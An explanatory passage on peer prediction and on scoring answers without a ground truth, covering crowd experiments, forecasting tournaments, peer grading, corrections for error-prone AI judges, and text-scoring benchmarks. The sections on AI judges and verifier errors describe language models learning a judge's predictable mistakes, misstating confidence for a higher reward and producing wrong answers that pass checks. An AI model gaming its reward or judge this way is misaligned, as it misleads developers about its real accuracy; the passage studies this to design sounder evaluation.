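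Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, a group visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears. The house was equally likely to be one of two types, one giving out 20% M&M's and the other 70%. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid her according to her own report and those of one or more other players. Most of the workers played in groups of three or four that stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's past reports. Each player received $1 plus her average payment per round.

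The experimenters tried four versions of Jurca and Faltings's payments. Honesty was an equilibrium in all of them:

| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended in honesty | Main uninformative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, "M&M's" pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% | All say "M&M's" (about 46% of games) |
| One peer, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | All say "gummy bears" (36%) |
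| Three peers, same answer not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | All answer at random (about 11%) |
| Three peers, same answer pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | All say "M&M's" (under 2%) |

The researchers classified the games by fitting a statistical model in which each player follows one of four strategies at a time and occasionally switches. A simpler method, which checked whether players' reports matched an equilibrium from some round onwards, gave almost the same results.

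Players were good at finding profitable agreements. In the second version, both answers paid the same, but several players said afterwards that they had settled on "gummy bears" because gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of sweets). The two versions with three peers made such agreements unattractive, but players still did not become honest. In the third version, more than half of the players reported almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the table rewarded.

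Of the nearly 2,000 workers, 411 played alone and were paid 90 cents per round whatever they reported. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with only 15% to 20% of players in the first, third and fourth peer-prediction versions.

The groups differed in more than how they were paid, since the people on flat pay had no partners and saw nobody else's reports. The comparison also provides little evidence about effort, because players only had to look at a sweet, and honesty was easiest when nothing depended on the answer. For a task such as marking essays, flat pay would give people no reason to read the essays. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when honest answers take much more work than strategic ones.

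Weaver and Prelec's participants were mostly honest after being told that honesty pays. Players in this game had to work out the incentives themselves, and most were not honest. The two studies used different mechanisms and tasks, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. But a mechanism with an honest equilibrium clearly isn't enough to make people honest.

### Predicting other forecasters

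Some forecasts can't be scored against the outcome because it comes too late or not at all. A forecast of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century can't be checked for a hundred years, and nobody can observe how many deaths a rejected policy would have prevented. For such questions, Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which adapts output agreement to numbers. A forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to another group's median.

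To see whether accuracy suffers, they first tried the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Everyone got $5, and they randomly assigned people to three groups with different rules for winning one of five $100 prizes. The errors below are on a scale where 0 is the average of the first group and lower is better:

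| Who won the $100 prizes | People | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at random | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| The five closest to the real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| The five closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

*Superforecasters* are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 17 who took part had a median error of −0.87.

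Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against the truth. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates instead of only the middle one, it did slightly but significantly worse (−0.51 compared with −0.61). Few people have a reason to lie about the weather, so both kinds of prize presumably improved accuracy by making people try harder, which fits the extra time they spent.

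However, the participants were predicting what a panel of experts would say, not what other participants would say. The superforecasters in the study were competing to match the real outcomes, so nobody had reason to expect them to agree on low-effort answers. The experiment shows that people will work to match a good reference answer, but it doesn't show that a group will produce one when its members are scored only against each other.

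The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of twelve forecasters with strong records estimated US deaths from COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster earned more for estimates close to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

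The teams agreed with each other but shared large errors. The forecasters' combined median estimates were 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The real figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. The policy rankings are harder to check. The forecasters considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they asked about was considerably stricter than many of the rules and recommendations used in the United States.

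Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for guessing the consensus when they have reason to think it is wrong. Karger and colleagues give an example with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for future pandemic deaths. They can win by researching the question and all saying 500 million, or by all saying zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others have to do it too to win. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues more generally that if all the teams expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

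But this doesn't help a forecaster who knows something the others don't. Suppose a published model predicts 100,000 deaths, and her own equally reliable analysis predicts 200,000. Her honest forecast is 150,000, and she expects other people's private analyses to average 150,000 as well. If they honestly combine these with the published figure, their forecasts will average 125,000, so reciprocal scoring pays her most for reporting 125,000. If she expects them to make the same adjustment, she should report 112,500. Repeating this reasoning moves her report towards 100,000, the published figure, which reflects nobody's private analysis.

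This doesn't happen in Karger and colleagues' mathematical model because there is no published figure, so each forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as her best guess about the truth. Karger and colleagues also assume that forecasters care somewhat about being right. In the example with the published figure, if everyone cared equally about being right and matching the others, the forecaster would report about 133,000, which is still below her honest forecast.

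Their practical remedy is to use large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. The forecaster can then use the evidence without worrying that the other team hasn't seen it. The COVID-19 teams were much smaller. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at 15%.

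In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring on threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it later that year, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things other than correctly forecasting human extinction, since nobody could collect that prize. It rewarded, for example, persuading other participants, forecasting smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, and predicting what others would say.

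The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on these questions. These results are more a test of the forecasters than of reciprocal scoring, because participants faced several incentives at once and the long-run questions are still unresolved.

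### Do the best graders earn the most?

At EPFL, a Swiss university, Radanovic and colleagues gave students extra credit for marking each other's quizzes in an artificial intelligence course. Students whose credit came from a version of the peer truth serum marked more accurately than students under simpler schemes. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that the experiment didn't show whether these students were more honest or just worked harder.

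Burrell and Schoenebeck instead studied whether the students who mark best also get the most credit, a property they call *measurement integrity*. A guarantee about average payments isn't enough here because students care about the credit they actually receive and, as Burrell and Schoenebeck put it, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this by simulation. In each term, 500 students handed in up to 15 assignments, and each student marked four others' work per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Students differed in leniency and effort, and more effort made their impressions less noisy. All students reported their impressions honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck then compared each student's total credit with how far her marks were from the true grades.

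One of the best methods was very simple. It gives students more credit the closer their marks are to the average of the four marks that each piece of work receives. Over many assignments, this credit was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy. A version that adjusted for each student's estimated leniency and reliability did at least as well. Most peer-prediction payments, including correlated agreement and the peer truth serum, ranked students less reliably than the simple methods. They tend to need a lot of data, and their payments depend heavily on luck. The determinant payment gave everyone zero unless Burrell and Schoenebeck changed the set-up, because with eleven possible marks it requires two students to mark at least 22 of the same pieces of work.

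Two peer-prediction payments did better because they used a statistical model of how students mark. One of them calculates how many times likelier a pair of marks is on the same piece of work than on different ones. If this ratio is L for two students' marks on the same piece of work, and M for their marks on two different pieces, the payment is

1 + log L − M

When the model is right, M averages 1, so the average payment equals the mutual information between the two students' marks. The model supplies information that would otherwise require far more marks than a class can provide.

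Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the test with almost 11,000 real marks from four terms of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five methods performed best: the two based on distance from an estimated grade, the two that used the statistical model, and output agreement. However, some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the students' marks, which may have favoured methods that reward closeness to the average.

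Students can game the simple method. In a second simulation, Burrell and Schoenebeck had one honest student in a class of 100 switch to a dishonest strategy, and counted how many places she gained in the ranking. Under the simple method, she gained places by moving her marks towards the expected average, no matter how many of her classmates did the same. For example, if the expected average was 7, she would give a 5 to work she thought deserved a 3.

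Under the mutual information payment, none of the strategies Burrell and Schoenebeck tested raised the student's rank by more than a negligible amount on average. So a teacher would do better with the simple method if she trusts her students, and with the model-based payment if she expects them to game the system. However, Burrell and Schoenebeck tested only a few easy strategies and left out the possibility of students agreeing on superficial features such as spelling mistakes.

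## Can the scores of an error-prone AI judge be corrected?

Developers often measure a language model's accuracy by having an AI judge grade its answers and reporting the share that pass. Suppose the judge has the same error rates as the lenient observer, so it fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two error rates as its illustration.

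### The corrected pass rate

To measure the judge's error rates, the developer has people grade a sample of answers, called the *calibration set*, and compares their grades with the judge's. Say a model has answered 1,200 questions. People grade a random 200 of the answers and find 160 correct and 40 wrong. The judge fails 16 of the correct ones and passes 12 of the wrong ones, so e+ is 0.1 and e- is 0.3. The judge passes 780 of the other 1,000 answers.

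If the model's true accuracy is a, the judge's pass rate is (1 − e+)a + e-(1 − a). Solving for a gives

accuracy = (pass rate − e-) / (1 − e+ − e-)

which here is (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.8. This is the *Rogan-Gladen* formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The Rogan-Gladen estimate equals the average surrogate Brier score of a model that reports probability 1 for every answer. Replacing the pass rate in its formula with a single verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) gives (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17 for a pass and (0 − 0.3)/0.6 = −0.5 for a fail. These are the surrogate Brier scores for a report of 1, and their average over 780 passes and 220 fails is again 0.8.

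### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures only how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the gap between the human and the judge's pass rates on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human grades and lets the judge adjust them:

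human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. In the example, the best value is about 0.47.

The methods differ in how they treat chance variation. The judge passed 78% of the labelled answers. Suppose that it had passed only 75% of the unlabelled ones, which could easily happen by luck:

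| Method | Estimated accuracy | Typical 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 75% | ±8.9 points |
| PPI | 77% | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | 78.6% | ±4.7 points |

Rogan-Gladen divides by 0.6, so a drop of 3 points becomes a drop of 5. With these numbers, the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use either Rogan-Gladen or plain PPI. PPI++ helps, making 200 human labels about as informative as 278.

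In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no grades PPI++ reaches the best possible precision. They also simulated sets of 2,000 answers, 1% to 10% of which had human labels. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

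Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They took three pairs of models, with between 414 and 494 comparisons each, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the human choices. They used 10% of the human choices for calibration, built 90% confidence intervals for how often people preferred the first model, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits:

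| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | Not reported | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the pair |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | About 90% |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers most of the scale from 0 to 1 is useless, but PPI++ also had only modest success. Each calibration set contained only 41 to 49 human choices, and the standard formula would give an interval about 0.25 wide from those choices alone, so the judges seem to have added almost nothing on this task.

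Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Rogan-Gladen. They worked out when it beats using the same number of human labels to grade the model directly, assuming the judge can grade unlimited answers for free. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be the better choice. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

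### Reusing one calibration set

Rogan-Gladen may let a developer measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later model, which PPI doesn't allow. Suppose the labelled answers come from an older model that was right half the time. The judge passes 60% of those answers, 10 points too many, so PPI subtracts 10 points from the new model's 78% pass rate and estimates its accuracy at 68%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 80%, because its correction depends only on how the judge treats correct and wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/(1 − e+ − e-) makes PPI++ work with another model's labels, but also turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

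Reusing the judge's error rates is safe only if they are the same for every model. Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but writes more persuasively, so the judge passes half of its wrong answers. Its pass rate is 82%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an accuracy of 87%. The correction therefore widens the second model's undeserved lead from 4 points in the raw verdicts to almost 7.

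Fiedler found differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Two judges graded answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows 1 − e+ − e-, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

| Subject and judge | Grading Gemma 3 | Grading Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
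| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared calibration set widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which made the wrong conclusion look more certain. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true figure.

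In the maths results, the models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models. The shared correction still made Gemma 3 look clearly less accurate with both judges. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them, which uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

The error rates of Chen and colleagues' judges also varied with the models being compared. GPT-4o-mini's value of 1 − e+ − e− was 0.43 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure was estimated from fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

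### References made by a classifier

Scoring reports against a machine's prediction predates AI judges. In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* (2017), Liu and Chen considered people who label items with measurable features, such as websites. To score one person's label for an item, the designer trains a classifier on everyone else's labels and uses its prediction for that item as the reference answer. The training method accounts for errors in the labels, so with enough honest labels the classifier approaches the one that error-free labels would have produced.

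Most items then need only one human label, and the items don't have to be alike. Liu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the features predict the truth better than chance. An adapted version rules out constant answers and relabelling as equilibria. This is possible because the payments depend on the items' features as well as on the reports. The designer has to know how common each true label is.

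But a classifier makes similar mistakes on similar items, so an agent who can see the same features may learn where those mistakes are. A language model may learn where its AI judge makes mistakes in the same way.

### A model that foresees the judge's errors

Suppose a model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the developer rewards it with the surrogate Brier score, computed from the judge's verdict. If the model has information showing that one of its answers is wrong, but none about whether the judge will notice, the correction works as intended, and the model earns a higher reward on average by reporting a low probability for that answer.

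Now suppose that the model also knows the judge will pass the answer:

| | Claims the answer is right | Admits it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without correction | 1 | 0 |
| Payment with correction | 1.17 | −0.17 |

With the correction, the model gains 1.33 from lying instead of 1. This happens with any judge that sometimes fails correct answers, because the correction raises the score for agreeing with a pass to make up for those failures. Here the model gets the higher score by lying about a wrong answer.

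The conditional independence that Liu and colleagues assume has failed, as it did for the forecaster who could recognise polished but bad items.

Some of an AI judge's errors are predictable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which judges such as GPT-4o passed between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A model trained on such a judge's scores could get wrong answers passed just by learning to open with that promise.

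An unbiased estimate of accuracy can therefore be a bad reward, because a reward changes which answers the model gives. Suppose the model in the example learns to phrase its wrong answers so that the judge passes all of them. It is still right 80% of the time, but its pass rate rises to 92%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an impossible accuracy of 103%. The developer notices, collects new human labels and finds that e- is now 1. The formula then gives (0.92 − 1)/(−0.1) = 0.8, which is correct. But if she uses it to reward single answers, a pass earns 0 and a fail earns 10. The average over the model's current answers is still 0.8, but the model can now earn 10 every time by writing nonsense that the judge rejects.

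### Training on corrected verdicts

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, developers train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution. Cai and colleagues replaced the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with the corrected ones, which are 1.17 and −0.5 in the running example. They also tried a version that needs only e+. It multiplies the training update by e+ after a pass and by e+ − 1 after a fail, or 0.1 and −0.9 here. The average weight is then 0 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. This version also avoids dividing by a small number.

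A common training method cancels the first correction. It has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of four answers pass, each passing answer gets 0.58 and the failing one gets −1.73, whether the rewards were the uncorrected 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.17 and −0.5. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this step.

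Cai and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. Both corrections beat uncorrected training, whether the errors were artificial or came from real checkers, and they still worked in tests where the errors did not follow the assumed pattern. However, the researchers acknowledge that when errors depend on what an answer says, the formulas correct only the average and leave some bias.

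If errors are random, the uncorrected reward still favors correct answers, which earn 0.9 on average, while wrong ones earn 0.3. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds, in a mathematical model of training, that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the judge is better than chance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, the danger comes from systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger.

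*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a check passes every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Training can then raise the reward while making the model worse. For example, if the model's correct answers fall from 60% to 50% while its accepted errors rise from 10% to 40%, its pass rate rises from 70% to 90%. Accepted errors can also lead to more accepted errors, because the more of them the model produces, the more often training rewards them.

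No formula based only on the judge's verdicts can solve this problem, because it would give a wrong answer that the judge accepts the same reward as a correct one. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the questions, answers, verdicts and training updates looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Without other information about correctness, no method is guaranteed to reduce the number of accepted wrong answers without also reducing the number of correct ones.

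Moya and colleagues propose to *audit* some of the accepted answers, which means finding out whether they are really correct. They use the audited answers to steer training directly, away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. The Rogan-Gladen formula also needs true labels, but it reduces them to two averages. Moya and colleagues prove that their method works if the steering is strong enough to outweigh the check's own reward for errors. In their experiment with a language model, training on verdicts alone raised the reward while correctness fell, and adding the audits reversed the decline.

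## How can free-text answers be scored without a correct answer?

So far, agents have reported verdicts, grades or probabilities. But an editor usually learns more from a reviewer's written reasons than from a grade. Payments for matching reports don't work for text, because two reviewers who make the same point almost never use the same words. The designer also can't estimate how often each pair of answers occurs, because almost every answer is unique. The Bayesian truth serum would require reviewers to predict what share of people will write each possible review, which nobody could do.

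Counting the words an answer shares with other answers is a poor way to score it. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) scored about 180 student reviews of class project proposals by each review's overlap with other reviews of the same proposal. An instructor had also graded the reviews for quality. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.02 for BLEU and −0.24 for ROUGE-L, two standard measures of word overlap.

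### Paying for better predictions

A newer approach uses a *predictor model*, a language model whose only job is to estimate how likely a text is. The designer gets two estimates of the probability of a peer's text, one without the agent's text in view and one with it. She then pays the agent

log Pr(peer's text, given the agent's text) − log Pr(peer's text)

For example, suppose a peer's review consists of the remark that the experiments are too small. The predictor gives this remark a probability of 0.02 without the agent's review and 0.08 with it. The agent earns ln 0.08 − ln 0.02 = ln 4, or about 1.39. If her review had lowered the probability to 0.01, she would have lost about 0.69.

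Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To get the probability of a whole review, the designer multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This probability is tiny for a long review, but the score depends only on the ratio between the two estimates. If the agent's text makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, she earns 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8.

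When the probabilities are right, this payment equals the mutual information between the two reports on average. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(y given x) / Pr(y) = Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is exactly what Shannon's formula averages. In the running example, two honest observers each earn 0.09 when both say "high", 0.78 when both say "low" and −0.41 when they disagree. The average is 0.050, the same figure as before. Payments based only on a limited number of reports can't match Shannon's formula, but this one can do so with a single question because the probabilities come from the predictor.

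### A source, a target and an expert

The idea comes from a mechanism for people that Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) describe in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. Three agents each see something about the same item. One of them, the *expert*, predicts what a second, the *target*, will report, then predicts it again after learning what the third, the *source*, reported. A random draw decides which of the two reporting agents is the source.

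The expert earns the sum of the logarithmic scores of her two predictions, so she does best by stating her real beliefs. The target earns nothing. The source earns the score of the second prediction minus three times the score of the first. The source can't affect the first prediction, so she has the same incentive as if she received only the improvement in score between the two. The factor of three makes the three payments add up to twice that improvement. If the first prediction gives the target's answer a probability of 0.02 and the second gives it 0.08, the source gets 9.21 and the expert −6.44, for a total of 2.77, or 2 × ln 4.

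Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that the agents' total expected payment is higher than in any other equilibrium, except those where agents merely relabel their answers. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, the agents can differ in taste and skill, and their errors don't have to be independent. But the agents must have a common prior, and different reports from the source must lead to different predictions for at least one signal the expert might have.

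A second version rewards the target instead of the source for the improvement. This works because the logarithmic score is symmetric, so a report by the target that fits the source's report well also predicts that report well. The Brier score lacks this symmetry, and Schoenebeck and Yu give an example in which it would reward the target for lying. They also show that the information score in the original Bayesian truth serum is a special case of this version in a very large crowd.

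The expert's job is demanding for a person, so they suggest that a learning algorithm could do it. They warn that the algorithm may need to see the item itself. If two critics agree about dramas but disagree about comedies, an algorithm that doesn't know the film's genre will be bad at predicting one critic's opinion from the other's.

### Paying for written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the expert with a language model. Its *Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism* is Miller and colleagues' scheme with the logarithmic score, where the language model supplies the forecast that each review implies. The mechanism pays only the first of the two logarithms above, which leaves the agent's incentives unchanged.

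A reviewer could still raise their score by skimming the abstract and paraphrasing it, since other reviews will mention the same topic. The *Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism* therefore gives the predictor a synopsis of the item, such as the abstract, before the agent's review. Suppose a paraphrase of the abstract would raise the predicted probability of a peer's remark from 0.02 to 0.06, and a careful review would raise it to 0.08. Without the synopsis, the paraphrase scores ln 3 = 1.10 and the careful review scores ln 4 = 1.39. With the synopsis, the probability starts at 0.06, so the paraphrase scores 0 and the careful review scores 0.29, which is the same lead as before.

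This partly solves the problem of shared features. A designer can remove the reward for reporting easily obtained information by including it in the synopsis, but agents can still coordinate on features the synopsis leaves out.

Lu and colleagues tested the mechanisms on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 first rewrote each review in a standard format, to remove differences in style and superficial content. Llama 2, a model whose token probabilities are accessible, then served as the predictor. In each trial, the researchers scored one human review against another of the same item, replaced the first with a worse one, and scored it again. For the conference reviews, the score fell by the following amounts:

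| Synopsis | What replaced the human review | Average fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A review of another paper | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| None | The same review without every other point | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| None | The same review without every other sentence | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| None | A review by GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| None | A review by GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| Abstract | A review by GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
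| Abstract | A review by GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

All of these drops are statistically significant, and the synopsis made it easier to tell GPT-4's reviews from human ones. But the scores of single reviews are very noisy. The changes roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that GPT-4's review outscored the human one about 44% of the time without the synopsis and 36% of the time with it. Even a review of the wrong paper would score higher about 15% of the time. On Yelp, removing every other sentence lowered the score by only 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3. Lu and colleagues suspect that restaurant reviews are too short and varied for the predictor to do well.

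They also assumed, without checking, that the human reviews were better than GPT-4's. The peer's review was always human, so a replacement review written by a human might have scored well partly because people notice similar things.

### A benchmark for judgement

Xu and colleagues turned the payment into GEM, a method for grading language models. A model writes a review of a paper and is scored by how much its review raises the log probability of a human review of the same paper. GEM-S is the version with a synopsis. The human review serves as a reference answer, but it doesn't have to be particularly good.

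On the student reviews, GEM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the instructor's grades, and GEM-S's scores had 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when it graded the reviews directly.

They then had 20 models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023. The table shows average scores for some of the models, without a synopsis and with two different ones. The last column adds a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors mention.

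| Model | No synopsis | Abstract | Abstract and authors' own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the scores measure something real. But DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored below Llama 3.1 8B in all three columns. We can't tell from the scores whether its reviews were worse or just less like human ones.

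Xu and colleagues propose repeating the benchmark every year with new papers and reviews, so that models can't have memorised them. The published results lack this protection, because the 2023 reviews were public before these models came out. The benchmark also depends on reference reviews written by humans. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text by GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score.

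### When the predictor's probabilities are wrong

Wrong probabilities from the predictor can cause lies to be rewarded, for the same reason that a wrong prior from the designer can. Lu and colleagues therefore prove only an approximate guarantee. If the predictor's probabilities are within ε of the true ones, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, then an agent whose peer works hard and reports honestly can gain at most ε by not doing the same. They call this assumption strong, and nobody knows ε for real reviews. If the designer multiplies the payments by 20 to make careful reading worthwhile, the possible gain from lying also grows 20-fold.

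The benchmark results show that the probabilities can't all be right. Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 with Llama 3.1 70B as the predictor and 60.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, and at most one of these numbers can be the information its reviews really shared with the human ones. In general, the average score equals

mutual information + error without the agent's text − error with the agent's text

where each error is the average log probability that the predictor loses by not knowing the true distribution. A weak predictor can therefore inflate scores, if the agent's text mainly helps it guess what kind of document to expect.

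The first error doesn't affect comparisons, because it is the same for everyone scored against the same references. This may be why the two predictors ranked the 20 models almost identically (correlation 0.93) even though their scores were so different. The second error can differ between agents. An agent whose text is easier for the predictor to use will score higher than another that provides the same information, and two predictors from the same family may share this bias.

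### Style and length

Mutual information includes everything two texts have in common. If careful reviewers tend to write long, formal reviews, a long, formal review helps predict a peer's text even if it contains no useful criticism.

Lu and colleagues found signs of this when they skipped the rewriting step. Without a synopsis, replacing a human review with GPT-4's no longer lowered the score. With the abstract added, the score fell again, but by nearly as much for GPT-4 (12.9) as for GPT-3.5 (13.8). They suspect that the predictor was responding to style, since the two models write in a similar style that differs from people's.

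Xu and colleagues tested the problem directly by changing reviews in ways that should lower the score and in ways that shouldn't raise it. The table shows the average change in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| The same, with the gaps filled by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
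| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was better at detecting missing sentences, but it gave higher scores to reworded reviews, padded reviews, and a review made up by a model given only the abstract. GEM and GEM-S didn't reward any of these changes.

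Much of this resistance seems to come from the rewriting step, for which Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o. When they used Llama 3.2 90B instead, rewording by Llama 3.1 raised the GEM score by 0.12 standard deviations and padding raised it by 0.14. The correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27. So the designer still relies on a language model to identify the substance of an answer, and an agent might learn to write padding that survives the rewriting.

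### Correct points that nobody else makes

With the right probabilities, a reviewer doesn't lose on average by reporting something others often miss, as long as they have some chance of noticing it too. Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error, and each reviewer independently finds it 20% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The probability that a peer reports an error is then 2% for a randomly chosen paper, but 20% if the reviewer has found one herself. If she reports it, she earns ln 10 = 2.30 when her peer does too, and loses 0.20 when he doesn't, which happens four times out of five. Her average is 0.30, compared with −0.04 if she keeps quiet.

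This depends on the predictor taking into account that most reviewers miss such errors. If it raised the peer's probability to 80% after reading her report, she would lose 0.53 on average and do better to leave the error out. If nobody else could ever find the error, reporting it would earn her nothing even with a perfect predictor, so she would have no reason to look for it.

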